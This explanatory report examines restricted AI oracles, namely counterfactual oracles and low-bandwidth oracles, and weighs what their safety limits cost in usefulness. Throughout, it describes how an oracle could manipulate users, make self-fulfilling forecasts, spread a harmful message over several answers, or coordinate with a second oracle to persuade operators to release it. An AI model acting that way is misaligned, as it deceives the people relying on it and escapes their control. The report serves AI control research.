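# Restricted AI Oracles: What Safety Costs in Usefulness, and Whether Less Constrained Systems Would Outcompete Them

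## What is a restricted oracle, and why restrict it?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A doctor might ask it for a diagnosis, or a trader for next month's share price, and each would then decide what to do with the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate. If very capable AI is dangerous because of what it might do, one could try building a system that only answers questions.

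Oracles are usually contrasted with agents, which are AIs that take actions themselves, such as running code, spending money or sending messages. An oracle could recommend a product to a shopper but would have to leave the purchase to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is and how wide a range of actions it has. The agents now on the market fit this definition well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as AI models with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, which pursue goals that users set in ordinary language and need much less human oversight.

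Researchers usually reason about both kinds of system in terms of reward, a score that training or design pushes the system to maximize. For an oracle that makes forecasts, the natural reward is accuracy. Someone waits for the outcome, and the closer the answer was to it, the higher the score. The outcome, or an expert judgement used in its place, is called the ground truth. An episode is one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. Short episodes matter for safety because a system whose reward depends on a long run of questions could increase its total reward by giving a bad answer now that makes later questions easier.

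### Why answering questions is not safe in itself

People have long proposed oracles on the theory that a machine that only answers questions needs no goals, and so cannot have bad ones. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that to produce good answers, a system must decide what information to gather, choose how to approach the problem and pick one response from an enormous number of possibilities. Such a process is a powerful search for a narrow target, and powerful searches have side effects. This is a fair reply, but it does not specify what would go wrong. Later work is more concrete because it examines which answers the system is rewarded for giving.

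*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, the prediction itself may bankrupt the company. The forecast is then accurate, and the system receives full reward. This is a self-confirming prediction, meaning one that comes true partly because people read it. A forecast of a steady price might also have come true, and the company would have survived.

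So accuracy alone does not settle which answer the system gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, treats this as the central problem. Typically, several answers would each still hold after being announced, and a capable system could learn to use whatever rule selects among them to influence what people do. Heitzig's concern is with this choice among answers rather than with influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them.

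Human forecasters have less influence than the bankruptcy story suggests. *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, a finance paper, found that only 12% of changes in stock analysts' recommendations visibly moved the stock's price. The influential changes came disproportionately from star analysts and analysts who had moved prices before. An oracle with a long record of being right would presumably be similarly influential, so the 12% figure offers little reassurance. Forecasts also influence outcomes outside finance. Machine-learning researchers call this effect performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, describes it as common wherever a model's predictions concern people.

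Proper scoring rules do not fix this problem. Under these rules, forecasters earn the best expected score by reporting their true expectations, but this is guaranteed only when the forecast cannot alter the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast differs from what the forecaster expects to happen after publishing it, even though a different forecast would match the forecaster's expectations after publication. In their simulations of a simple artificial setting, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

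The harm can be large even if the machine isn't plotting anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose a group of patients has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care, the risk drops to 20%, and the forecast is off by more than 50 percentage points. A forecast of exactly 70% doesn't trigger the care, so the risk stays at 90% and the forecast is off by only 20 points. The best-scoring forecast therefore leaves these patients without the care. Hudson also points out that, more generally, proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when outcomes are close to certain. A forecaster that can influence outcomes therefore scores better in a more predictable world, whether or not that world is better for people.

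It does not follow that every forecasting program behaves this way. As Everitt and colleagues note, a system that learns from examples which its own answers could not have affected will go on answering as if it had no influence, even after people start acting on what it tells them. Most ordinary prediction software is like this. Hudson lists several ways in which the problem could nonetheless return:

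- the system might search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score;
- developers or markets might keep whichever systems score best, and so select for influence without intending to;
- a system trained only on historical data might generalise badly to a setting where its answers do have effects.

A developer could also use a very different training method, whose incentives nobody has worked out yet. Whether the manipulation problem arises therefore depends on how people build and select the system. But I think a developer could easily create the conditions for it by accident, and might not notice.

 

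The problem gets worse if the reward depends on anything beyond the accuracy of the one answer. If a system's score also rises with its future opportunities, or with control over its own grading, an answer that leads users to give it more freedom could score higher than any accurate answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from this worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They observe that even if the computer running the oracle is perfectly sealed, the answers still get out, and a sufficiently knowledgeable system might use them to trick or persuade the people in charge.

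### What careful users can do

Some of the remedies are older than the two designs. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". According to LessWrong, the paper's topics include physical security, the chance that an oracle will trick the people around it, and which questions may be safe to ask.

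A narrow question leaves less room for an answer that serves some other purpose, and a short answer leaves less room for persuasion. Keeping conversations short gives the system less chance to learn about the person it is talking to and adjust to them. Checking answers catches falsehoods before anyone relies on them.

But all of this depends on the discipline of the people asking, and it doesn't change the oracle's incentives. Checking predictions against outcomes also helps less than it seems to when the predictions are self-confirming. A forecast that a share will be worthless in a week can cause the collapse it predicts, and the check would then count it as accurate.

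### Two designs that change the incentive

Stuart Armstrong, then working on AI risk at Oxford, and Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University tried to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its users, rather than rely on users to resist manipulation. In this report, a restricted oracle is an oracle with further limits on how it earns reward or what it may say, so that it gains nothing by manipulating its users. An unrestricted oracle also only answers questions, but it gives free-form answers, holds conversations and has no special limit on its reward.

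Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an assumption they call "deliberately pessimistic". They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and as choosing whatever answer brings the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to free it, and that freedom brings the highest reward available. An unrestricted oracle would then give that answer, whatever the question was. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim to know that such an answer exists, and they say that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people this way. They assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones, so they don't have to argue about how gullible the users are. The restrictions may therefore be tighter than a weaker system would need.

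The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random event determines whether anyone will. Usually the operators shut the oracle down without reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, in what is called an erasure, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. The oracle can't earn reward by swaying readers, because it is rewarded only when there are none. It does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden. For the stock forecast, this means predicting the price in a world where the forecast never appeared, so the oracle gains nothing by announcing a collapse in order to cause one. The oracle's safety depends on the automatic grader being hard to manipulate. The next section describes the exact reward and its drawbacks.

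People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, but the oracle must choose each answer from a short list that they have drawn up in advance and believe to be harmless. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving the oracle a list of companies and asking which one's shares will do best over the coming week. The users read the choice, act on it if they like, and reward the oracle once the week's prices are known. Naming a company may still raise its share price, so self-confirming predictions remain possible. But the oracle cannot compose its own message, so it could give an answer that would free it only if the people who wrote the list had included one by mistake.

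Both designs require the oracle to maximize reward only within the current episode. Otherwise, it could spread a harmful message over several answers, each innocent when read alone.

### What the restrictions cost, and compared with what

Two years later Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to the two designs. His announcement, *Contest* (2019), calls the designs safer than unrestricted oracles and adds that "this safety comes at a price". Users cannot ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify what a question means. The counterfactual oracle has a stranger drawback, which is that its answer describes a world where nobody saw that answer, not the world its readers live in.

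Armstrong is comparing restricted oracles with another oracle here. The 2012 paper compared oracles with "unrestricted AI", meaning AI that can act in the world, when it called oracles safer. The similar wording makes the two comparisons easy to confuse, but they measure different losses.

Comparing a restricted oracle with an unrestricted one isolates how much usefulness the restrictions remove, because both systems only answer questions and a person has to carry out whatever the answer recommends. They differ in which questions people can ask, how much an answer can contain, whether people can follow up, and whether someone or something can grade the result before the episode ends. A cleverly worded question might recover some of the lost usefulness.

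Comparing any oracle with an agent isolates the effect of keeping a person between the answer and the action. Even with an unrestricted oracle, someone has to read the advice, decide whether to trust it and do the work. An agent skips those steps, which saves time and wages but removes a chance to stop a mistake. Asking better questions or permitting more answers does little to reduce the delay.

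The gap in usefulness between a restricted and an unrestricted oracle may differ in size from the gap between an oracle and an agent. If the question is which of ten drug candidates to test first, a low-bandwidth oracle might serve nearly as well as an unrestricted one, since the useful part of the answer is a single name. For running a warehouse minute by minute, both oracles would be far worse than an agent. The old objection that restricted oracles would lose out to less constrained systems can rest on either gap, and the remedy depends on which. If agents win because they act without waiting for people, lifting every restriction on the oracle would not make it competitive.

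## What does it cost to reward only answers that nobody reads?

If operators always switched an oracle off before anyone read or graded its answer, it could gain nothing by manipulating readers or by being right. The counterfactual oracle design gives the oracle a reason to be right by hiding a small random share of answers from people and having an automatic system grade those.

### How the reward works

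For each question, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle the reward

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle is asked to predict, such as a company's share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. E is the erasure, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the answer and the eventual outcome.

The random draw happens only after the oracle has answered. If the answer isn't erased, the reward is 0 and people can read the answer immediately, so they don't have to wait three months for a three-month forecast. The automatic system grades erased answers later, once it can get the outcome from a source chosen in advance.

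The scoring rule has to be proper, so that the oracle does best by reporting the true expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. Suppose a share is equally likely to end up at 40 or 60. An answer of 50 misses by 10 either way, for an expected score of −100. An answer of 60 is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half, for an expected score of −200. In general, writing 𝔼 for the expected value,

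𝔼[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (𝔼(F) − o)²

The first term, the variance of F, measures how uncertain the outcome is. An answer that nobody reads can't change this variance. The second term is zero only when o = 𝔼(F), so 𝔼(F) is the best answer.

Some natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. Suppose a lawsuit has a 30% chance of bringing a company 100 and otherwise brings nothing. If the rule penalized the distance between answer and outcome, the best answer would be 0. If it penalized the squared distance, the best answer would be 30, the expected value. For probability forecasts, another proper rule is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already train large language models on an equivalent measure, so this part of the design is ordinary.

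With ε as the probability of an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

𝔼(R) = ε × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − ε) × 0

where the bar means "given that". The second term covers the answers people read. It is zero whatever the answer says, so a manipulative answer earns no more than an honest one. In the first term nobody has seen the answer, so the answer can't have affected F. The oracle therefore does best with

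o = 𝔼(F | E)

which is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The erasure rate scales the expected score of every possible answer by the same factor, so the best answer is the same at 1% as at 50%.

All this assumes that the oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, it would have no reason to make that answer accurate or harmless, because nothing it said would earn a reward. If it could influence the draw, it might try to avoid being graded, since under squared error a graded answer scores at most 0 and a read answer always scores 0.

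An answer can contain more than one number, but the scoring then needs more care. Suppose users want the most likely of several outcomes, together with its probability. Under squared error, the oracle could name an outcome that will almost certainly not happen, give it a probability near zero and score almost perfectly. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a different proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast a higher expected score when the named outcome is more likely. In one version, its expected score is the square of the outcome's probability. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected scores for naming them are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

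### How much feedback is left

With an erasure rate of ε, about εN out of N answers get a grade. A trading firm might ask 100 separate questions a day, each about a price 90 days ahead, with an erasure rate of 1%. On an average day it can read 99 answers immediately and loses one, though on about 37% of days it loses none. The first grades arrive on day 91. By then the firm has asked 9,000 questions and acted on answers that the oracle's own grading system hasn't checked.

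| Erasure rate | Answers lost in the first year | Grades received by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 37 | about 28 |
| 1% | 365 | 275 |
| 10% | 3,650 | 2,750 |

An oracle graded on every answer would have received 27,500 grades by the end of the year. At an erasure rate of 1%, the restriction cuts that number by a factor of 100. It does not cause the 90-day wait for each grade, which would have been the same without it.

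How much this matters depends on what the system has already learned. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, which doesn't need grades to become accurate, only the prospect of being graded. A system that starts from nothing has to learn from the grades on erased answers, and the trading firm would need about 590 days to collect its first 500. The system would also be slow to detect changes in the market, since each grade reflects a forecast made three months earlier.

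Medical statisticians face a similar trade-off. Doctors use a risk score called ASPRE to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The aspirin lowers the risk of the women who take it. If statisticians later refit the score to those women's outcomes, the new score will underestimate the risk to similar women. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients and refitting it only to their outcomes. The withheld scores play the same role as an oracle's erased answers.

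They also calculated that the best group size for a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years was 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6%. This figure is a rough guide because they lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data resembling it. A second method, which assumed less about how fast the score improves with more data, gave 13,313 at almost the same total cost. Under their simpler assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients would need a group twice as large, and the share going without the score would halve.

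This is encouraging for an oracle with many users, though the comparison is slightly too favorable. ASPRE answers the same question about every patient, so each outcome helps it with the next. A general oracle's one graded answer of the day might be about the price of copper, and it would learn little from that about predicting an election.

#### Asking more questions per erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer several questions at once, with a single draw that erases all the answers or none. The reward is then the sum of the scores:

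R = I_E × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)]

Bundling doesn't by itself increase the share of answers that are graded. If the trading firm puts its 100 daily questions into one bundle, it loses a whole day's answers about once in 100 days and gets 100 grades for them, which is still one a day on average. The firm gains by adding questions it had no need to ask. It could include 9,900 other prices, which would take some computing and data, and each erasure would then bring 10,000 grades. The grades would not be independent, however, because a crash during those 90 days would throw most of the forecasts off in the same direction.

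The guarantee still holds when several questions share one draw, and for related questions this is safer than separate draws. Suppose the oracle forecasts the share prices of an airline and its main rival, and the draw erases only the airline forecast. People read the rival's forecast and trade on it, which may move the airline's price too. The airline forecast then no longer describes a world the oracle hasn't influenced, and a system rewarded for both forecasts could use one to make the other come true. Erasing both together prevents this.

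#### Checking only a random few

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on his AI control blog, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme to save human time. The post considers systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, often faster than a person can follow. Whenever such a system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the person, it acts on its prediction of what they would say if consulted. A person who is consulted can take hours to reach a verdict, long after the system has acted.

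At 0.001%, the trading firm would get about one grade every 1,000 days. The rate makes more sense for a large fleet of machines that share what they learn, since ten million decisions a day would still produce 100 grades a day. Christiano also expects a sophisticated system to need few grades, because it can learn what people want from other evidence. For example, it can infer from a request to be careful with some boxes that people would object to dropping them. He would still keep the rate above zero, because weaker systems need the data and the people doing the checking need practice.

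In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano presents the idea as a version of normal machine-learning practice. People label a random sample of the cases a deployed system handles, chosen only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, and good behaviour on the sample implies good behaviour elsewhere. Christiano thinks this is more than most applications need.

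Random selection makes the graded answers typical of all the answers, but it doesn't stop an answer from affecting its own grade. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) adds that the correct label must be produced without any influence from the oracle's answer, which should stay isolated until a simple automatic process compares it with the label. If a person reads the answer before writing the label, a persuasive answer can earn a good grade. So although checking only 1% of answers saves a great deal of labour, the operators still have to keep that 1% hidden until the comparison.

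### The answers nobody may see

The trading firm loses only one answer in 100, but it can't choose which, so it might lose the most important one that year. Exempting urgent questions from erasure would defeat the design, because an oracle that could recognise an urgent question could predict that its answer would earn no reward.

In medicine, the loss falls on patients. Women in the group without the ASPRE score get care under ordinary guidelines, which are worse at identifying who needs aspirin, so more of them develop pre-eclampsia. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that this looks ethically doubtful, but argue that without such a group the score becomes less accurate for everyone. They proved that, if risks drift over time and some other simplifying conditions hold, the total loss from never updating the score, or from updating it with data from treated patients, grows at least in proportion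 to the population. With a group whose scores are withheld, it can grow more slowly. They accept that the method can't be used where it would be intolerable for even one person to go without a score, and that it is easier to defend for something like tooth decay.

Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out putting the question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle may foresee that people will do this, and its best answer then describes a world where its own answer is hidden but people have read the second oracle's. The influence that the erasure removed therefore returns through the second oracle. In their notation, the first oracle reports 𝔼(F | E₁) when the users wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome with both answers hidden.

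The ban is hard to enforce when the oracles have different owners. In the discussion below Wei Dai's post, a commenter imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one group's answer is hidden, people can still read the others, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other oracles have influenced. If the groups used the same random draw, all their answers would be hidden together. With independent draws, two oracles that each have a 1% chance of being hidden would both be hidden on only one question in 10,000, or about once every 100 days at the trading firm's pace. Rival trading firms are unlikely to coordinate their erasures unless someone forces them to.

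### Erasing answers only in a model

Other designs try to avoid losing any answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that learns from the real world, where it always displays its answers, but chooses them using a deliberately false model in which users always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best match the outcome in that model, then displays it in the real world. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because nobody in the model would read it.

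Holtman's design keeps the incentive but loses the real cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures provide, where nobody saw the answer. As he acknowledges, his design never records such cases, so the learning system has to extrapolate. He suggests using times when people were reading the answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable for a one-off question about next year's harvest. It would work badly for an oracle that publishes a forecast for the same share every morning, because traders would almost always have seen a recent one. Errors would also be hard to detect, since nobody observes what would have happened with a blank screen. A few real erasures could provide a test, but users would lose those answers.

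Bengio and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on agents, also suggest building the condition into the question, by asking a predictor how likely an event is given that its own output is deleted immediately. The assumption needn't be true, but if it flatly contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any number could pass as correct. They would also have a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the answer might do harm.

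A more recent proposal does not grade deployed answers at all. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after deployment affects that round of training. Any consequences that people observe can enter only a larger dataset for a later round. Nobody has to hide answers, and the predictor can also forecast what will happen once people read them. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, even a system bent on maximizing its reward gains nothing from manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead argue that their kind of training is unlikely to produce a system with aims of its own, an argument that depends on assumptions about how training works.

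### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Cheaper or more frequent erasures don't change what the counterfactual oracle's answer describes, which is a world where nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap in a small simulation with 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. When people do read it, investors and customers react, and

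profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast

where the baseline is the profit the company would have made with no forecast. The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was which company the question was about, and it learned only from erased answers.

The network's error fell to zero on the answers nobody read, but not on the ones people did read. For a company with a baseline of 6, the fully trained network forecasts 6. When people read that forecast, the actual profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Every company's actual profit is 1.3 times its forecast, so the mean squared error across all 26 companies is about 19.1. Further training can't reduce this error, because the network already predicts perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts.

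Publishing a corrected forecast doesn't solve the problem, since people react to the correction too. If they read 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88, and if they read 8.88, it rises to about 9.53. The process settles where the forecast p equals the profit it produces:

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p, so p = 10.5

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of the answers people read could forecast 10.5 and make no error, and the company would earn more. In this simulation that would do no harm, because each company has only one self-consistent forecast, the reader's reaction is a fixed formula, and the network is too simple to manipulate anyone. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy and earnings the design loses, but almost nothing of its benefit.

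The benefit is clearer when any of several forecasts would come true if published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published. Under their quadratic scoring rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts earn the same expected score, and both score higher than the 60% forecast. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy therefore wouldn't favor the calm outcome over the panic. A counterfactual oracle would report how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed no forecast, and that question has only one correct answer.

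Sometimes users need to know what would happen without the forecast. In Hudson's intensive-care example, a counterfactual oracle would report the 90% risk of death without extra care, and the doctors would step in. The forecast would then turn out wrong, as users hoped. Holtman makes the same point about warnings in general, since people ask about future risks in order to prevent them. A self-consistent forecast can be worse here. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and whose doctors give more treatment when the risk score is higher. A score of 30% might be self-consistent, but it would lead to milder treatment than the patient needs and leave the risk at 30%.

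The counterfactual answer is least useful when people want to know how things will go once they have read it. Heitzig objects that the assumption that nobody reads the answer is then plainly false. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. With no answer, the chance is 40%. If the oracle announces 40%, the investors are discouraged and the chance drops to about 31%, so a cautious founder could not even treat 40% as a lower limit.

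Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. It runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated announcements would approach. For the company above, the range is 6 to 10.5. A rule set in advance fixes both ends, so the oracle has nothing to choose. The result requires that people's reactions change smoothly, that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the values inside it would.

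The range is honest but wide: its top is 75% higher than its bottom. Finding the top requires knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate this. Erasures provide evidence only about the bottom. Learning the rest would require grading answers that people have read, which the counterfactual oracle is designed to avoid. Heitzig's safeguard is to have one network predict people's reactions and a separate, fixed procedure pick the range, so that the network is never rewarded for which answer gets published.

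## How much can an oracle say by choosing from a short list?

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward for answers that people read, a low-bandwidth oracle gets all its reward from them. Users of a low-bandwidth oracle rely on the short list of answers they wrote in advance to protect them, but the list also limits how much they can learn from each answer.

### Counting the bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the list of permitted answers L. If it has |L| entries, the oracle's choice conveys at most log₂|L| bits of information. One bit distinguishes two answers, and each further bit doubles that number, so five bits cover 32 answers, ten cover 1,024, and just under 20 cover a million.

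Free-form writing carries far more information than a choice from a short list. A page of 500 words has roughly 3,000 characters. Each character carries less than the 4.8 bits it would if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, because most letters in an English sentence are easy to guess from the ones before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the letters in printed text and estimated about one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure by having a language model predict 925 stories from Reddit.

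That would put a page at about 3,000 bits, which may be too high. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that web text becomes more predictable the more of it a model has already seen, with no sign of levelling off at around 10,000 characters. At half a bit per character, the page would carry 1,500 bits.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
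|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 32 companies | 32 | 5 |
| One of 1,024 options | 1,024 | 10 |
| One of a million projects | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| A page of prose | too many to list | very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 |

Even a choice from the million-entry list conveys only about 20 bits, roughly as much information as a phrase of 20 to 40 letters. But if the list contains a million molecules and one of them cures a disease, 20 bits are enough to identify it, which could be worth a great deal to a drug company.

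### Why people have to write the list

Suppose a foundation has 32 research plans, each ten pages long, and asks an oracle which is the most promising. The oracle's choice conveys only five bits, even though the foundation ends up with ten pages of text, because the plan's own 30,000 bits or so came from whoever wrote it. If the oracle had drafted all 32 plans, it would have had nearly a million bits to persuade the foundation, and limiting its final choice to five bits would not protect anyone.

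So people have to write the entries themselves or take them from an ordinary source, such as a stock exchange's list of companies. The oracle can then only select from the ideas it is given, so it can't recommend a treatment that no doctor thought to include. Users could add an entry for "none of these", but that answer wouldn't show what was missing and would be hard to grade.

People also have to check the list. At a minute per entry, one person could check 32 entries in about half an hour, but a million would take more than eight working years. A list of a million proposals for new machines would need to be checked one by one, though a list of company names hardly would.

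A longer list is also more likely to contain an answer that its authors have misjudged. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible answer in a million is dangerous in a way that no checker would notice. A list of 32 would have about a 0.003% chance of including such an answer, and a list of a million would have about a 63% chance. If the list did include one, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would find it.

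For users who want more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing every message shorter than that. This avoids writing out the entries, but nobody knows how long the shortest harmful message is, so the cautious response is to set the limit very low.

### How the reward completes the question

The list only partly defines the question. The rest depends on the reward. For the question of which company's shares will do best over the coming week, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer

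R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where o is the company the oracle names and r(o) is that company's place in the ranking at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 1, naming the worst earns 0, and a random pick earns 0.5 on average.

This formula rewards the oracle for naming the company with the best expected finish, which may not be the most likely winner. Suppose there are 32 companies. One is equally likely to finish first or last, so naming it has an expected reward of 0.5. Another is certain to finish second, so naming it earns 30/31, or about 0.97, and the oracle will choose it even though it can't come first. Users who want the most likely winner should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 otherwise. They have to decide this beforehand, because they can't hold a conversation with the oracle to explain what they meant.

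### Splitting a long question

A five-bit limit is less restrictive than it seems, because people can break a long question into short ones, as in the game of Twenty Questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom used this point in 2012 to argue that limiting the length of an oracle's answers need not limit what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke later added the condition that users must grade each part, and end that episode, before they ask for the next.

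This works for finding a faulty street lamp, for example. Suppose a town has 1,024 lamps on 32 circuits of 32 lamps each, and one faulty lamp keeps causing power cuts. An engineer asks the oracle which circuit has the fault, tests that circuit and rewards the oracle. The engineer then asks which lamp on the circuit is faulty. The two five-bit answers give as much information as one ten-bit answer, and the engineer could grade the first without knowing the second.

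Suppose users can judge only the complete answer. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second for the last five, then read both halves before rewarding either oracle. They have checked that each of the 32 entries is harmless alone, but not the 1,024 ways of pairing them. If some pair would persuade people to release the oracles, each oracle has an incentive to contribute its half. Grading the first answer before asking for the second removes that incentive, because the first oracle's reward no longer depends on what the two halves do together. A single oracle whose reward covers several questions poses the same danger.

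The condition is harder to meet when other people have oracles too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would be evidence that more could exist. If several firms consult their own oracles about the same market, each may follow the rule and still act before the others' answers are graded.

*Contest* uses the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. Armstrong has the oracle name one directly, which takes 20 bits. A five-bit limit allows only 32 options per answer, so the funders would need four answers, since three can cover only 32,768 projects. They could divide the million into 32 groups of 31,250, ask for the best group, divide that group into 32, and repeat until the oracle's fourth answer is a single project. If projects take a year to show results, the search takes four years rather than one.

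The funders also have to grade the first three choices, each of which names a group. They could fund a sample from the chosen group and measure its average value. But if one project is worth 100 and all the others are worth 1, the group containing it averages 1.003, which no affordable sample could distinguish from 1. Grading groups by their best project would mean running all 31,250 projects. Splitting would work better if good projects clustered, for example in certain research fields, though the funders might then find a good field and miss the best project. So the 2012 argument holds for the street lamps, but it fails when nobody can tell whether the first step was correct until the last one is done.

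### Answers that help themselves come true

People read the oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so they may help make the answer come true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results* still lists this among the fundamental problems with oracle predictions. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask about things the answer can't affect, such as which of 32 towns will have the most rain next week.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions where the answer has some effect, provided that it doesn't change which answer is best. They call such questions top answer preserving. The list includes a blank entry, ∅, which stands for no answer at all, and the condition is

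argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)]

where "argmax" means the entry o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the entry that would score best if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the entry that scores best when people read it and react. When the two match, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, and nobody has to hide anything.

Suppose that, without an answer from the oracle, shares in company A would rise by 10% over the week, B's by 6% and C's by 5%. If the users invest discreetly, the company the oracle names might gain an extra 2 percentage points. Naming B would lift it to only 8%, so A remains the best answer and the question meets the condition. If the users publish the answer and the named company gains an extra 8 points, B would reach 14% and C 13%. The oracle would then be deciding the outcome more than predicting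 it, and the question would fail the condition, because any of the three companies would finish first if named and earn the oracle the full reward.

The wording is identical in both cases. In this example, the condition holds as long as the boost from being named is smaller than A's four-point lead. Users would need to estimate both numbers before asking, but if they already knew A's lead, they would have little need for an oracle. In practice they would have to rely on rough judgement, perhaps keeping their trades small and avoiding markets where a little money moves the price.

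A short list does not prevent this kind of influence. In one version of Heitzig's startup example, a forecast of a 10% chance of success comes true if announced, and so does a forecast of 90%. A sensible list of nine round figures, from 10% to 90%, contains both, so the oracle could strongly affect the company's future by choosing between them, even though its answer carries only about three bits.

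An answer can also do damage without confirming itself exactly. In Hudson's intensive-care example, patients lost their extra care because of a forecast of 70 percent, which nobody checking a list of round percentages would cross out. Checking can catch an entry that is dangerous in itself, but here the danger comes from how the hospital reacts to an ordinary number.

### Funding the pick and a random rival

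Some questions have no obvious outcome to grade. If a foundation funds the project that the oracle recommends and it produces two decent papers, it's hard to tell whether that was a good choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the same list. After a year, judges compare the two, and the oracle gets a higher reward the better its pick did. The judges can use any standard, including their own opinion.

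Writing V(A) for the judged value of the oracle's pick and V(B) for that of the random rival, the expected reward is

𝔼(R) = 𝔼[V(A)] − 𝔼[V(B)]

The oracle can't control which rival the draw selects. If funding one project doesn't affect the other, the second term is the same whatever the oracle answers, so the oracle does best by naming the project with the highest expected value. The rival gives the judges something to compare the pick with.

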